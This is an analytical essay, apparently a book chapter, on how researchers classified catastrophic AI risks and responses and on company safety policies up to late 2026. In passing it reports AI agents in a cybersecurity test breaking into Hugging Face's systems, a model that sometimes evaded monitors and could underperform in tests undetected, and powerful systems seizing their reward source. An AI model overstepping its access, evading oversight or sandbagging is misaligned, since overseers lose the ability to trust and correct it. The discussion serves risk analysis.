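The categories also differ in what they suggest about blame. In an online discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant pointed out that negligence falls between misuse and accident, since a negligent developer intends no harm but is still at fault. Rohin Shah, another participant, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was the term that suggested nobody in particular had done wrong. Uber's engineers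 acted under pressure but also made a choice, and a court would want to know about both.

The structural perspective leads to different remedies. Within a country, legislatures and courts can change incentives for all companies at once through regulation and liability, but no authority can do the same for states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that international norms would need an agreed definition of the problem, agreed limits, technical means of monitoring them and credible penalties. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that rivals have sometimes established such norms, at least for a while.

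### Does a long list rule out a single solution?

Turchin and Denkenberger concluded from the length of their list that there is no one simple solution to AI safety, but length alone does not support this conclusion. A house can catch fire in dozens of ways, yet one sprinkler system may control most of the fires. In a fault tree, a single measure can prevent every listed catastrophe if it blocks at least one event in each minimal cut set. The number of scenarios also depends on how finely an author divides them. The paperclip maximiser, for example, could become a hundred entries if each product were counted separately.

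The variety of the scenarios is better evidence, because none of the following three measures would address them all. Aligning AI with its users' wishes would not stop a terrorist who wants to kill. Preventing self-improvement would remove most of the scenarios in the young and mature rows but leave killer drones and narrow AI viruses. A benevolent singleton might suppress later threats, but it would come too late for the earlier ones and might itself halt.

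A complete and effective ban on AI would prevent every catastrophe that AI causes. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that it would also leave other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, uncontrolled, and their table lists this as a risk of not having AI. That may be a good argument against a ban, but including it in the table settles the question in advance, because every policy on whether to build AI then carries a risk of catastrophe.

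A single measure may remove most of the risk even if none can prevent every catastrophe. Suppose forty independent scenarios each have a probability of 0.0001 and one more has a probability of 0.1. The forty together contribute about 0.004, so a measure that stopped only the most likely scenario would eliminate nearly all the danger. Turchin and Denkenberger left the relative probabilities to future work, and eight years later *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still found that analyses of pathways to catastrophe were difficult to use for ranking safeguards or setting thresholds. Turchin and Denkenberger's list therefore supports preparing several kinds of defence, but it does not show how to divide money and effort among them.

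## Classifying proposed responses, 2013 to 2019

While some researchers were still cataloguing catastrophes, others classified the proposed defences. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) cites more than 300 works, including papers, books and blog posts. Kaj Sotala then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The survey defines a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people. It mostly covers AGIs that cause harm despite their owners' good intentions, so it contains little about misuse.

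Sotala and Yampolskiy divided the proposals into three groups. Societal proposals concern what governments, researchers and the public do about AGI. External constraints limit from outside what a system can do. Internal constraints are features of the system's own design, above all its goals. Their verdicts on the main proposals were:

| Group | Proposal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Do nothing | Requires confidence in a doubtful premise |
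| | Integrate AGIs into law and the economy | Needs safe AGIs and a slow takeoff |
| | Regulate research | Worth supporting, though hard to achieve |
| | Enhance human abilities | Might buy time |
| | Relinquish the technology | Not viable |
| External | Confine the system | A first line of defence only |
| | Have AGIs police one another | Works only if most of them are safe |
| Internal | Build a system that only answers questions | A stepping stone, since owners could easily set it free |
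| | Have it learn human values | The most reliable long-term approach, if feasible |
| | Copy the human mind's architecture | Less reliable but perhaps easier |
| | Reward good behaviour | Unworkable |
| | Prove mathematically that its goals will not change | Very hard, but worth attempting |
| | Build an "AGI Nanny" to guard the world | Promising, but may not work |

### Societal responses

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, doing nothing makes sense only to someone who is confident that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that little useful work can be done yet, or that human extinction would not matter. They found no basis for confidence that AGI is very remote, because experts disagreed so widely about when it would arrive. They also compared AGI with asteroids. Scientists consider the prevention of impacts worth studying, though even one civilisation-threatening impact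 every 100,000 years would mean a chance of only about 0.1 per cent per century. The comparison justifies research into AGI risk, but more burdensome measures need a further argument.

Hanson favoured integration, arguing that people need not worry much about what AGIs want as long as they obey the law and respect property. Humans could then live like pensioners, whose savings the young do not seize. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered with the economic historian Gregory Clark's example of British working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Every horse could have kept its job at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. The analogy is imperfect because horses owned nothing, whereas Hanson's humans would live on their capital. A better objection in the survey is that much cleverer AGIs could strip people of their wealth through a series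 of lawful trades. Eventually only other AGIs would be strong enough to enforce the law, and they would need the right values themselves, so integration depends on solving the problem of internal design.

Proposals for regulation included review boards, modelled on those that oversee medical research, with the power to restrict or ban projects. The legal scholar Grant Wilson proposed a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether a technology gave reasonable cause for concern. If it did, states would have to regulate the research or prohibit it temporarily. Bostrom suggested slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but it is often unclear which is which. Better communication networks, for example, might give a rogue AGI more machines to seize, or might be harder to attack.

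Goertzel and Joel Pitt thought governments would probably not act until an "AGI Sputnik" made it obvious that AGI was possible. By then, developers might be able to finish an AGI before diplomats could negotiate a treaty. Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation despite these obstacles because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes.

### Limits on the system and its goals

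Sotala and Yampolskiy reported a consensus that external constraints could gain time with less advanced AGIs but would be useless against a truly superintelligent one. Constraints also make a system less useful, which gives its owners a reason to loosen them. In high-frequency trading, for instance, programs already acted too fast for a person to approve each decision. Even careless teams might use constraints that were cheap and ready-made, but they might then wrongly believe they had done enough.

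The survey rated value learning as more promising. In this approach, a system starts with many hypotheses about what people want and looks for the one that fits best. Human preferences change, conflict with one another and include preferences about preferences, as when an addict wants a drug but wishes not to want it. Yudkowsky therefore proposed that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Working this out for everyone on Earth might take an enormous amount of computation, and the system would have to behave safely before it had the answer.

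Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected training by reward because it is safe only while people control the rewards. A powerful system could seize the source of the rewards or alter the people who give them. Developers in the 2020s nevertheless made human approval a standard part of training language models. The objection concerns systems strong enough to overpower their supervisors, so the commercial success of those models does not refute it.

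The three groups overlap. Sotala and Yampolskiy listed AGIs that police one another as an external constraint but conceded that this was really a variant of internal design. They also described a similar network of AGIs in their discussion of regulation. The division is most useful for showing whether lawmakers, security engineers or AI designers would do the work. It is less useful for judging whether a plan would protect the whole world, because a proposal can work as intended where it is adopted while other developers ignore it.

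### Other people's AI

Sotala and Yampolskiy had noted that making some AGIs safe was not enough, and that a full solution must also make nearly all the others safe or stop them from doing great harm. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) bases its classification on this point. A *local solution* makes one AI safe, for example by giving it good goals, while a *global solution* ensures that no AI anywhere is dangerous. Most of the proposals in the earlier survey are local and can have global effect only through a further mechanism, such as an international agreement or the first safe AI becoming a singleton.

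Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford, had already worked on the problem of other people's AI. The slides for Dewey's 2014 talk *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* list safety engineering, regulation and "radical solutions" such as extreme surveillance. Dewey wrote that a complete plan was probably too hard because too little was known, and suggested working instead to make people in the future better informed, better coordinated and more knowledgeable about technical safety. The example was climate science, where part-time academic work and simple models had proved valuable long before anyone had a solution.

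A year later Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, turned to complete strategies after all. The paper starts from the observation that if every AI project carries some existential risk, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially. If each project has a probability *r* of causing an existential catastrophe, given that humanity has survived the earlier ones, the chance of surviving *n* projects is:

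P(survival) = (1 − *r*)ⁿ

At a risk of 1 per cent per project, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 69 projects. Cutting the risk to 0.1 per cent only delays that point to about 693 projects. Dewey concluded that some strategy must end the period of risk.

The decay assumes that the risk per project does not shrink towards zero. If the first project carried a 10 per cent risk and each later one half the risk of the one before, humanity would have about an 81 per cent chance of surviving any number of projects. Steady improvement in safety could therefore end the period of risk without one decisive event, but only if every new developer shared in the improvement. Dewey expected many projects to be unable or unwilling to make the necessary investment, and identified four classes of strategy that might plausibly work:

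- *International coordination*: states jointly restrict or manage dangerous development.
- *Sovereign AI*: a superintelligent system acts on its own judgement across the whole world and ends the danger.
- *AI-empowered project*: people keep control of a powerful AI and use its abilities to stop dangerous projects.
- *Other decisive technological advantage*: someone gains the same power through a technology other than AI.

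Dewey added that governments would probably get involved, by nationalising projects or restricting them, so any strategy had to survive their intervention.

### Four global solutions and five outcomes

Turchin and colleagues sorted global solutions mainly by how many advanced AIs would eventually exist:

1. *No AI*: a ban or some other obstacle prevents anyone from building AGI.
2. *One AI*: the first superintelligent AI, or a single international project, prevents the creation of others.
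3. *A net of AIs*: many AIs balance one another and act together against any rogue.
4. *Humans inside AI*: people become part of the system, for example as brains copied into software, through links between brains and computers, or as staff of an organisation that improves itself with the help of AI.

The fourth solution does not fit the sorting principle, since an AI that includes humans could be one system or many. It also needs one of the other solutions for protection. Turchin and colleagues adopted Bostrom's problem of a "second transition", in which a more powerful AI arises inside such a system and no longer needs the people. Preventing this would again require AI police. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne later classified the ways humanity might survive by which step fails in the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity. In their taxonomy, a research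 ban belongs with scientific barriers because both prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.

Turchin and colleagues also ranked the possible outcomes by human well-being:

1. *Last man*: at least one person survives, perhaps as a copy in software or in a kind of zoo.
2. *AI survivors*: a group of people survives and may partly rebuild civilisation, for instance because the AI halts or leaves Earth.
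3. *No AI*: nobody builds an AI capable of causing a global catastrophe.
4. *Better now*: civilisation continues in much its present form, with benefits such as cures for diseases.
5. *Infinite good*: a benevolent superintelligence fulfils human values to a degree that people cannot now imagine.

They considered levels 3, 4 and 5 acceptable, but wrote that humanity should not adopt a "no AI" solution, because it would mean giving up AI's benefits and competition would make it fail anyway. An acceptable outcome can still be a poor choice if a better one is available at little extra risk. The ranking contains no probabilities, so readers cannot use it to judge whether aiming at level 5 is worth a higher chance of level 1 or of extinction.

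In the referees' reports that the journal published with Turchin and colleagues' paper, one anonymous referee wrote that the fourfold division took little thought and asked what would determine which outcome occurred. The referee also objected that the paper took for granted that present-day states and a profit-driven economy would survive. In response, Turchin and colleagues stated their assumptions and concentrated on which local solutions could safely spread. They favoured Eric Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services*, a collection of narrow superhuman tools with no overall agent, and selling safe, limited AIs so cheaply that fewer people would need to build their own. They acknowledged a warning from the writer Gwern Branwen that tools become more efficient when they can act for themselves. Companies later turned question-answering language models into agents that carry out tasks.

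### One well-aligned system, ten rivals

Suppose a company builds an AGI that reliably does what its developers want, and they want nothing harmful. Ten other projects will succeed within a few years, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If the first system had carried the same 5 per cent risk, the chance would have been about 0.57, so aligning that system perfectly raised humanity's chance of survival by only about three percentage points.

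In Sotala and Yampolskiy's scheme, the company has solved internal design and now needs a societal response. Regulators could require other developers to adopt its methods, or governments could pay to spread them. If all ten rivals adopted the methods and this halved the risk from each, the chance of survival would rise to 0.975¹⁰, or about 0.78. If only five did, it would be about 0.68.

Turchin and colleagues would ask how the local solution could become global. The company's AI could stop the rival projects and so become the "one AI". Alternatively, the company could sell copies that monitor one another and everyone else's systems. It could also make its AI part of an organisation of people and machines, though that organisation would still have to deal with outsiders. A strict "no AI" policy would require states to ban the ten rival systems and shut down the safe one too.

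Dewey's scheme also classifies responses by who acts. Under international coordination, states restrain the ten projects by agreement. The developers could instead give the AI freedom to act as a sovereign, or keep it under their command and use it to restrain their rivals. The remaining strategy would rely on some other technology and might not need the new AI.

If policing removed all danger from the rivals but had a probability *q* of causing an existential catastrophe itself, the chance of survival would be 1 − *q*. With the same figures as before, policing would do better than sharing the methods with all ten rivals only if *q* were below about 0.22. This comparison counts only existential catastrophes, so it leaves out a limited war or a lasting loss of political freedom.

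### Whether a ban needs a world government

Turchin and colleagues thought a ban on self-improving AI could work only under a powerful global government. They considered a United Nations body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety rules and inspects nuclear sites. When inspections fail, states fall back on sanctions or military action. An AI agency would need to act much faster and have the power to use force against laboratories, so Turchin and colleagues called it equivalent to a world government designed to contain AI. They expected states to accept such a body only after a spectacular accident, such as an AI virus that hijacked hundreds of aircraft and crashed them into nuclear power stations.

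Elsewhere the paper sets a lower requirement, under which laws in the most developed countries might serve as a proxy for a global ban and military coalitions could enforce it against smaller states. This seems closer to the truth, because the hard part is getting the great powers to agree, with or without a world government. If they all agreed, a treaty and a coalition could handle most of the enforcement, and if one nuclear-armed power refused, there would be no world government to compel it.

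There are good reasons to doubt that such an agreement would last. Sotala and Yampolskiy shared Vinge's worry that if one party holds back, a rival will develop the technology first. They added that AGI is easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons and that nobody has drawn a clear line between narrow AI and AGI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the stronger claim that states cannot credibly promise to give up a military advantage while their adversaries might cheat. It concludes that AI would require more coordination than successful arms control has ever achieved.

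The researcher Carl Shulman suggested that states could verify one another's restraint with machine inspectors, which could examine secret sites but report only treaty violations. States would still have to trust the inspectors' code. Sotala and Yampolskiy observed that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which ordinary surveillance might detect.

A ban on a scarce input such as computer chips would be easier to check than a ban on ideas. Turchin and colleagues counted about 200 chip factories worldwide, each costing billions of dollars. Only a few can make the most advanced processors, so inspectors could concentrate on those. Closing them would stop the supply of new chips, but existing computers would remain in use and might already be enough to build AGI. Switching off large data centres would work faster, at a heavy economic cost. The programmer Anthony Berglas proposed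 destroying powerful processors as well as halting production, but later decided that effective restrictions on hardware were impossible.

The danger of a later takeoff also depends on what the delay restricts. If research stops while chips keep improving, the first AGI will arrive when there is enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of copies. Sotala and Yampolskiy called this a hardware overhang. Goertzel and Pitt therefore argued for developing AGI early, while primitive hardware would keep progress gradual. Limiting chip production would reduce the overhang, so the argument is much weaker against pausing both research and chip production than against pausing research alone.

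Turchin and colleagues listed other possible causes of delay, including heavy regulation, public fear and a loss of interest in AI like the two that had earlier cut its funding. Ordinary economic trouble would probably not cause a delay, since they found no measurable slowdown after the 2008 recession. They also noted that slowing research everywhere takes global cooperation, while a single group can speed it up alone.

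The historical record of relinquishment is mixed. As examples, the environmental writer Bill McKibben cited China giving up seafaring in the 1400s, Japan giving up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries more recently giving up the pesticide DDT and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that China now has a navy, that Japan fought in the Second World War, and that DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably lacks. They found no case of people permanently giving up a comparable general-purpose technology. This is a strong argument against permanent relinquishment but a weaker one against delay. A pause in AI development could be shorter than Japan's pause in firearms and still give safety researchers several more decades.

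### Policing by the first AI

Goertzel's AGI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. It would prevent the development of dangerous technologies for a set period and then hand over control to a more advanced AI. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making the Nanny safe would mean solving nearly all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. Turchin and colleagues replied that the Nanny could have limited general intelligence and rely on a vast store of data, with opaque neural networks that would be hard for it to improve. However, the opacity would also make its goals harder for people to check, and a Nanny with limited intelligence might lose to a stronger rival.

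The guardian would also have to gain power over everyone else. If a first AI built in the United States stopped a Chinese project, China could treat this as an act of war. Turchin and colleagues feared that even the intention to build such an AI might provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike. They added that governments might restrict the publication of safety research if it recommended programming the first AI to take over the world. Such restrictions would obstruct the work needed to make other AIs safe.

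Defenders of a guardian AI have proposed gentler approaches. A superintelligent negotiator might offer each country a deal that the country would prefer to conflict. Dewey distinguished a proactive AI, which prevents rivals from existing, from a reactive one, which acts to limit the danger only if another AI takes off. A reactive AI would provoke less fear, but to act in time it would still need to know what was happening inside other countries' laboratories.

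A single international project would avoid a takeover by one state if all the leading developers joined. *The Tragedy of Productivity* accepts that this could end the race but warns that it would replace a failure of coordination with a dangerous concentration of power. Turchin and colleagues thought in 2019 that it might already be getting too late to create such a project, because many large companies had their own programmes.

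They also suggested that the first major project might be unusually careful. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had investigated whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, while the later Soviet and Indian programmes took less care. Three nuclear programmes are weak evidence about AI, and a project can be careful without being overtaken only while it has a long lead.

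A net of AIs would avoid giving one machine all the power. Turchin and colleagues compared the net to an immune system, since many AIs together should be more intelligent than any single rogue AI. Because the AIs would have different goals, one mistake in defining human values would also be less likely to determine the whole outcome. But a rogue AI could do irreversible harm before the others reacted, and if most of the AIs had the same flaw, they might unite against humans.

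A net also requires several AIs to reach a high level at about the same time. Near-simultaneous invention does happen, as in 1876, when two inventors applied for telephone patents within three hours of each other. Turchin and colleagues again assumed about 100 teams, enough for several takeoffs to overlap. But they also cited a model by Bostrom and others in which more competing teams mean greater overall risk, because teams neglect safety to win. The competition needed to produce a balanced net would therefore make each AI in it less likely to be safe.

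## Levels of AI capability and the company safety rules tied to them, 2023 to 2026

The classifications of the 2010s offered no test of how close a system was to being dangerous. This began to matter in 2023, when companies were selling general-purpose language models to the public and experts disagreed over whether some of them already counted as AGI. Researchers at Google DeepMind responded with numbered levels of AI capability, like those engineers use for self-driving cars. Meanwhile, AI companies began to write rules that tied specific safeguards to specific abilities.

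### The Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared nine ways of defining AGI, from Alan Turing's imitation game to OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They drew six principles from the comparison:

1. Judge what a system can do, whatever the process behind it. Consciousness and human-like understanding are not requirements.
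2. Measure both generality (the range of tasks) and performance (how well the system does them).
3. Count cognitive tasks, and metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but do not require a robot body.
4. Ask what a system could do, even if nobody has deployed it.
5. Test tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically.
6. Describe the path to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

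The performance levels compare a system with people:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | A calculator |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
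| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared with literate, fluent speakers. A narrow system must reach a level only on its own task, while a general one must reach it on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues put the ChatGPT of September 2023 at level 1 of the general scale because it wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but was weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. They listed no system at any higher general level, including level 5, which would be superintelligence.

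Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks count or how many a system must pass. Their definition requires "most" tasks, but in discussing tests they expected the figure to be very high, though probably below 100 per cent. The threshold can change a model's rating. Suppose a model is tested on 100 tasks and reaches at least the Competent level on 85, the Expert level on 70 and the Exceptional level on 40. The model is an Expert AGI if a level requires more than half the tasks, a Competent AGI if it requires 80, and only an Emerging AGI if it requires 90. Morris and colleagues also left open whether the people in the comparison may use AI tools, which would raise the human standard as the tools improved. They wanted researchers from many organisations and disciplines to settle these questions, and proposed a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks.

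### Autonomy as a separate scale

Performance does not determine how much freedom people give a system. A company could build an AGI and use it only to check grammar. Morris and colleagues therefore added a scale for the working relationship between person and machine, with some of the risks that each step introduces:

| Autonomy level | Role of the AI | Example risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Those that already exist |
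| 1: Tool | Does routine sub-tasks under full human direction | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | Takes a substantial role, but only when asked | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Works with a person as an equal | Attachment to machines as if they were people, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | Leads the work, with human guidance | Mass loss of jobs, widespread ennui |
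| 5: Agent | Acts with full autonomy | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues expected capability to "unlock" these levels of autonomy in order, and thought that level 5 would probably need an Exceptional AGI or a superintelligence. Companies gave models a good deal of autonomy much sooner. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents were arguably not at level 5, because the definition assumes an AI that behaves as intended without constant oversight and consults a person when it should. If so, the table puts misalignment in the wrong row, since the danger comes from giving autonomy to systems that do not yet meet the definition.

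### Two other scales

OpenAI created a simpler scale for its own use. According to a Bloomberg report of July 2024, its five levels are chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as a highly educated person, agents that act on a user's behalf, "innovators" that help with invention, and systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. At the time, OpenAI placed itself on the first level, close to the second. It defined the levels by kind of work, without percentiles, and assumed that useful agents would come before useful inventors.

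*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It proposes scoring models on ten equally weighted areas, based on a standard psychological theory of human abilities. The areas include mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory storage. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent.

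This scoring method specifies which tasks count and how much. But the equal weights are a choice, and a system can get a high total despite a serious gap. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. A system with that same zero and full marks in the other nine areas would score 90 per cent, yet it would be unable to learn a job over several months.

### Where the models of late 2026 stand

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the solutions of many hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it in *The Mathocalypse* that month. Specialists had tried for years to prove the conjecture, so level 5 is a reasonable description of AI capability on this task. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations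 in theoretical physics, and it got 49 right.

Yet models of the same generation fail most of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and compares their results with a professional's work. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Fable 5.2 did at least as well as the professional on 41.3 per cent of projects. GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 per cent. Because draws count as successes, a second professional of equal skill would score at least 50 per cent, so both models are below the Competent level on this kind of work. The gap is closing quickly, as the best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5 per cent.

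Any single rating of an AI system's general level therefore depends mostly on which tasks are tested. When Astra came out in September, OpenAI announced "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That claim is defensible if AGI means Competent AGI and the tests lean towards mathematics, science and code. It is much harder to defend under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues match with Exceptional AGI. OpenAI's ladder of levels has a similar problem, because the company's models did the work of innovators in mathematics while they were still unreliable as agents doing freelance work.

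An overall level can also hide danger, as the older single scales of intelligence did. Morris and colleagues expected most concerns about existential risk to arise at the Exceptional level and above, but they also warned that a system could be dangerous if it learned chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. Under their safety rules, companies deal with this by testing each dangerous ability separately.

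### From levels to rules

Anthropic published the earliest of these policies in September 2023, with AI Safety Levels modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. OpenAI followed later that year and Google DeepMind in 2024. All three companies work backwards from a threat. They ask what a model would have to be able to do to make the threat serious, test for that ability, and add safeguards if they find it. The thresholds below come from Anthropic's version of July 2026, OpenAI's of April 2025 and DeepMind's of September 2025:

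| Threat | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training; a separate threshold covers novel weapons | *High*: helps novices make known weapons. *Critical*: helps experts make new ones, or completes the whole process with laboratory equipment | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds severe harm |
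| Cyberattacks | No threshold | *High*: automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. *Critical*: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe harm |
| Automated AI research | Replaces all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | *High*: equals a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. *Critical*: fully automates AI research | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates the work of any AI team at Google |
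| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| Misalignment | Systems with enough access and ability to commit serious sabotage | Under study, with no threshold of its own | Reasoning good enough to undermine human control |

### Anthropic's policy

In the early editions, a company whose model reached a threshold could not proceed without the required safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the text of May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or already had the stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. Later editions turned most of these requirements into statements of intent. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists in one column what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and in another what the whole industry should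 do. Anthropic promises only to try to advance the industry column. It argues that if careful developers pause alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company still calls its existing protections ASL-3, but it no longer draws up fixed lists of controls for future levels.

Anthropic has committed to maintaining or improving its protections against AI help with known chemical and biological weapons. These include classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers), limited exemptions for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters. It will extend these protections to more kinds of request to cover novel weapons. Anthropic thinks that protecting the industry as a whole would probably require developers to have security strong enough to stop even well-funded groups from stealing a model.

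The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible main cause. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective scale grows 9 times (3 × 3). At double the pace, two years of growth would happen in one, and effective scale would grow 81 times (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since twice the effort need not bring twice the progress.

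In July 2026 Anthropic also specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI only restores progress to its usual rate when it would otherwise have fallen to half that rate. This makes sense for a rule meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but it allows AI to take over much of the research before the threshold is crossed. Even under the older wording, Anthropic (2026) found it increasingly difficult to rule out that the threshold had been crossed. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that such judgements were more subjective than it would like.

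If a model crosses this line, the company plans to log and analyse all its critical development work, test the model's alignment systematically, and have at least one outside reviewer examine its published risk report. Anthropic commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor, and the commitment lapses if it loses that lead. The second is when all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. Neither covers a close race between careless companies, where delay would hurt the company most and a binding promise would matter most.

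Some obligations have grown. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, has been able to demand an outside review of a report, and it must approve the reviewers.

### OpenAI's framework and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI sets thresholds for a threat only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for the Critical level, and the framework required it to halt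 further development at that level until it had.

The same revision loosened other rules. OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also moved persuasion from the framework to its usage rules. DeepMind, by contrast, added its threshold for manipulation five months later.

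Astra was the first test of the halt rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in the model. It paused some training for two weeks and held its largest run for longer, but continued smaller work under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical designation. In tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The same announcement declared the safeguards sufficient for release, and OpenAI released the model two days later. OpenAI had slowed down considerably, but whether it complied with the rule to "halt" depends on when the duty began and whether the stricter controls met a standard that it was still developing.

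Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, attackers can try more than once. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten different disguises would have a probability of about 0.59 (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting past the model's refusals at least once. Attempts are rarely independent, and OpenAI has safeguards beyond the refusals, including classifiers, account monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

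Monitoring also guards against misaligned actions by the model itself, and the evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra broke explicit safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, but was better at controlling its written reasoning and sometimes evaded the company's monitors when instructed to. A model that behaves well but is harder to monitor is safe only if the tests of its behaviour are reliable, and such a model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected.

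OpenAI has since acknowledged that the framework needs rebuilding. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) it promised a revision that covers training as well as release. It estimated that its expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to about a fifth of the activity it watches. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and recommends structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and reward.)

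### DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes a critical capability level as the point at which a model, without safeguards, could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For misuse and automated research, it pairs each level with a recommended standard of security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. DeepMind takes these standards from a five-step scale by the research organisation RAND. The framework recommends step 2 for most levels, step 3 for accelerated AI research, and step 4 for full automation of research.

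Before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, DeepMind prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The September 2025 version extended this to large-scale internal use of models that can speed up or automate AI research, since such a model could do damage inside the company without being released. Like Anthropic, DeepMind cautions that one company's security measures achieve much less if others do not adopt them.

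### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its new model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a sharp increase in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations to find and repair weaknesses in their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so no threshold required this decision. On 2 April the company had clarified that it might hold back a model even where it had not committed to do so. At OpenAI, similar evidence would have led to a formal classification and a list of required safeguards. Anthropic took a strong precaution on its own judgement, and its policy did not require it to do the same in future cases.

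Giving defenders early access helps only while attackers lack a comparable tool. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but found the practical gain in discovering them unclear. If rivals had kept to the trend, defenders would have had until about November, but OpenAI released Astra in September.

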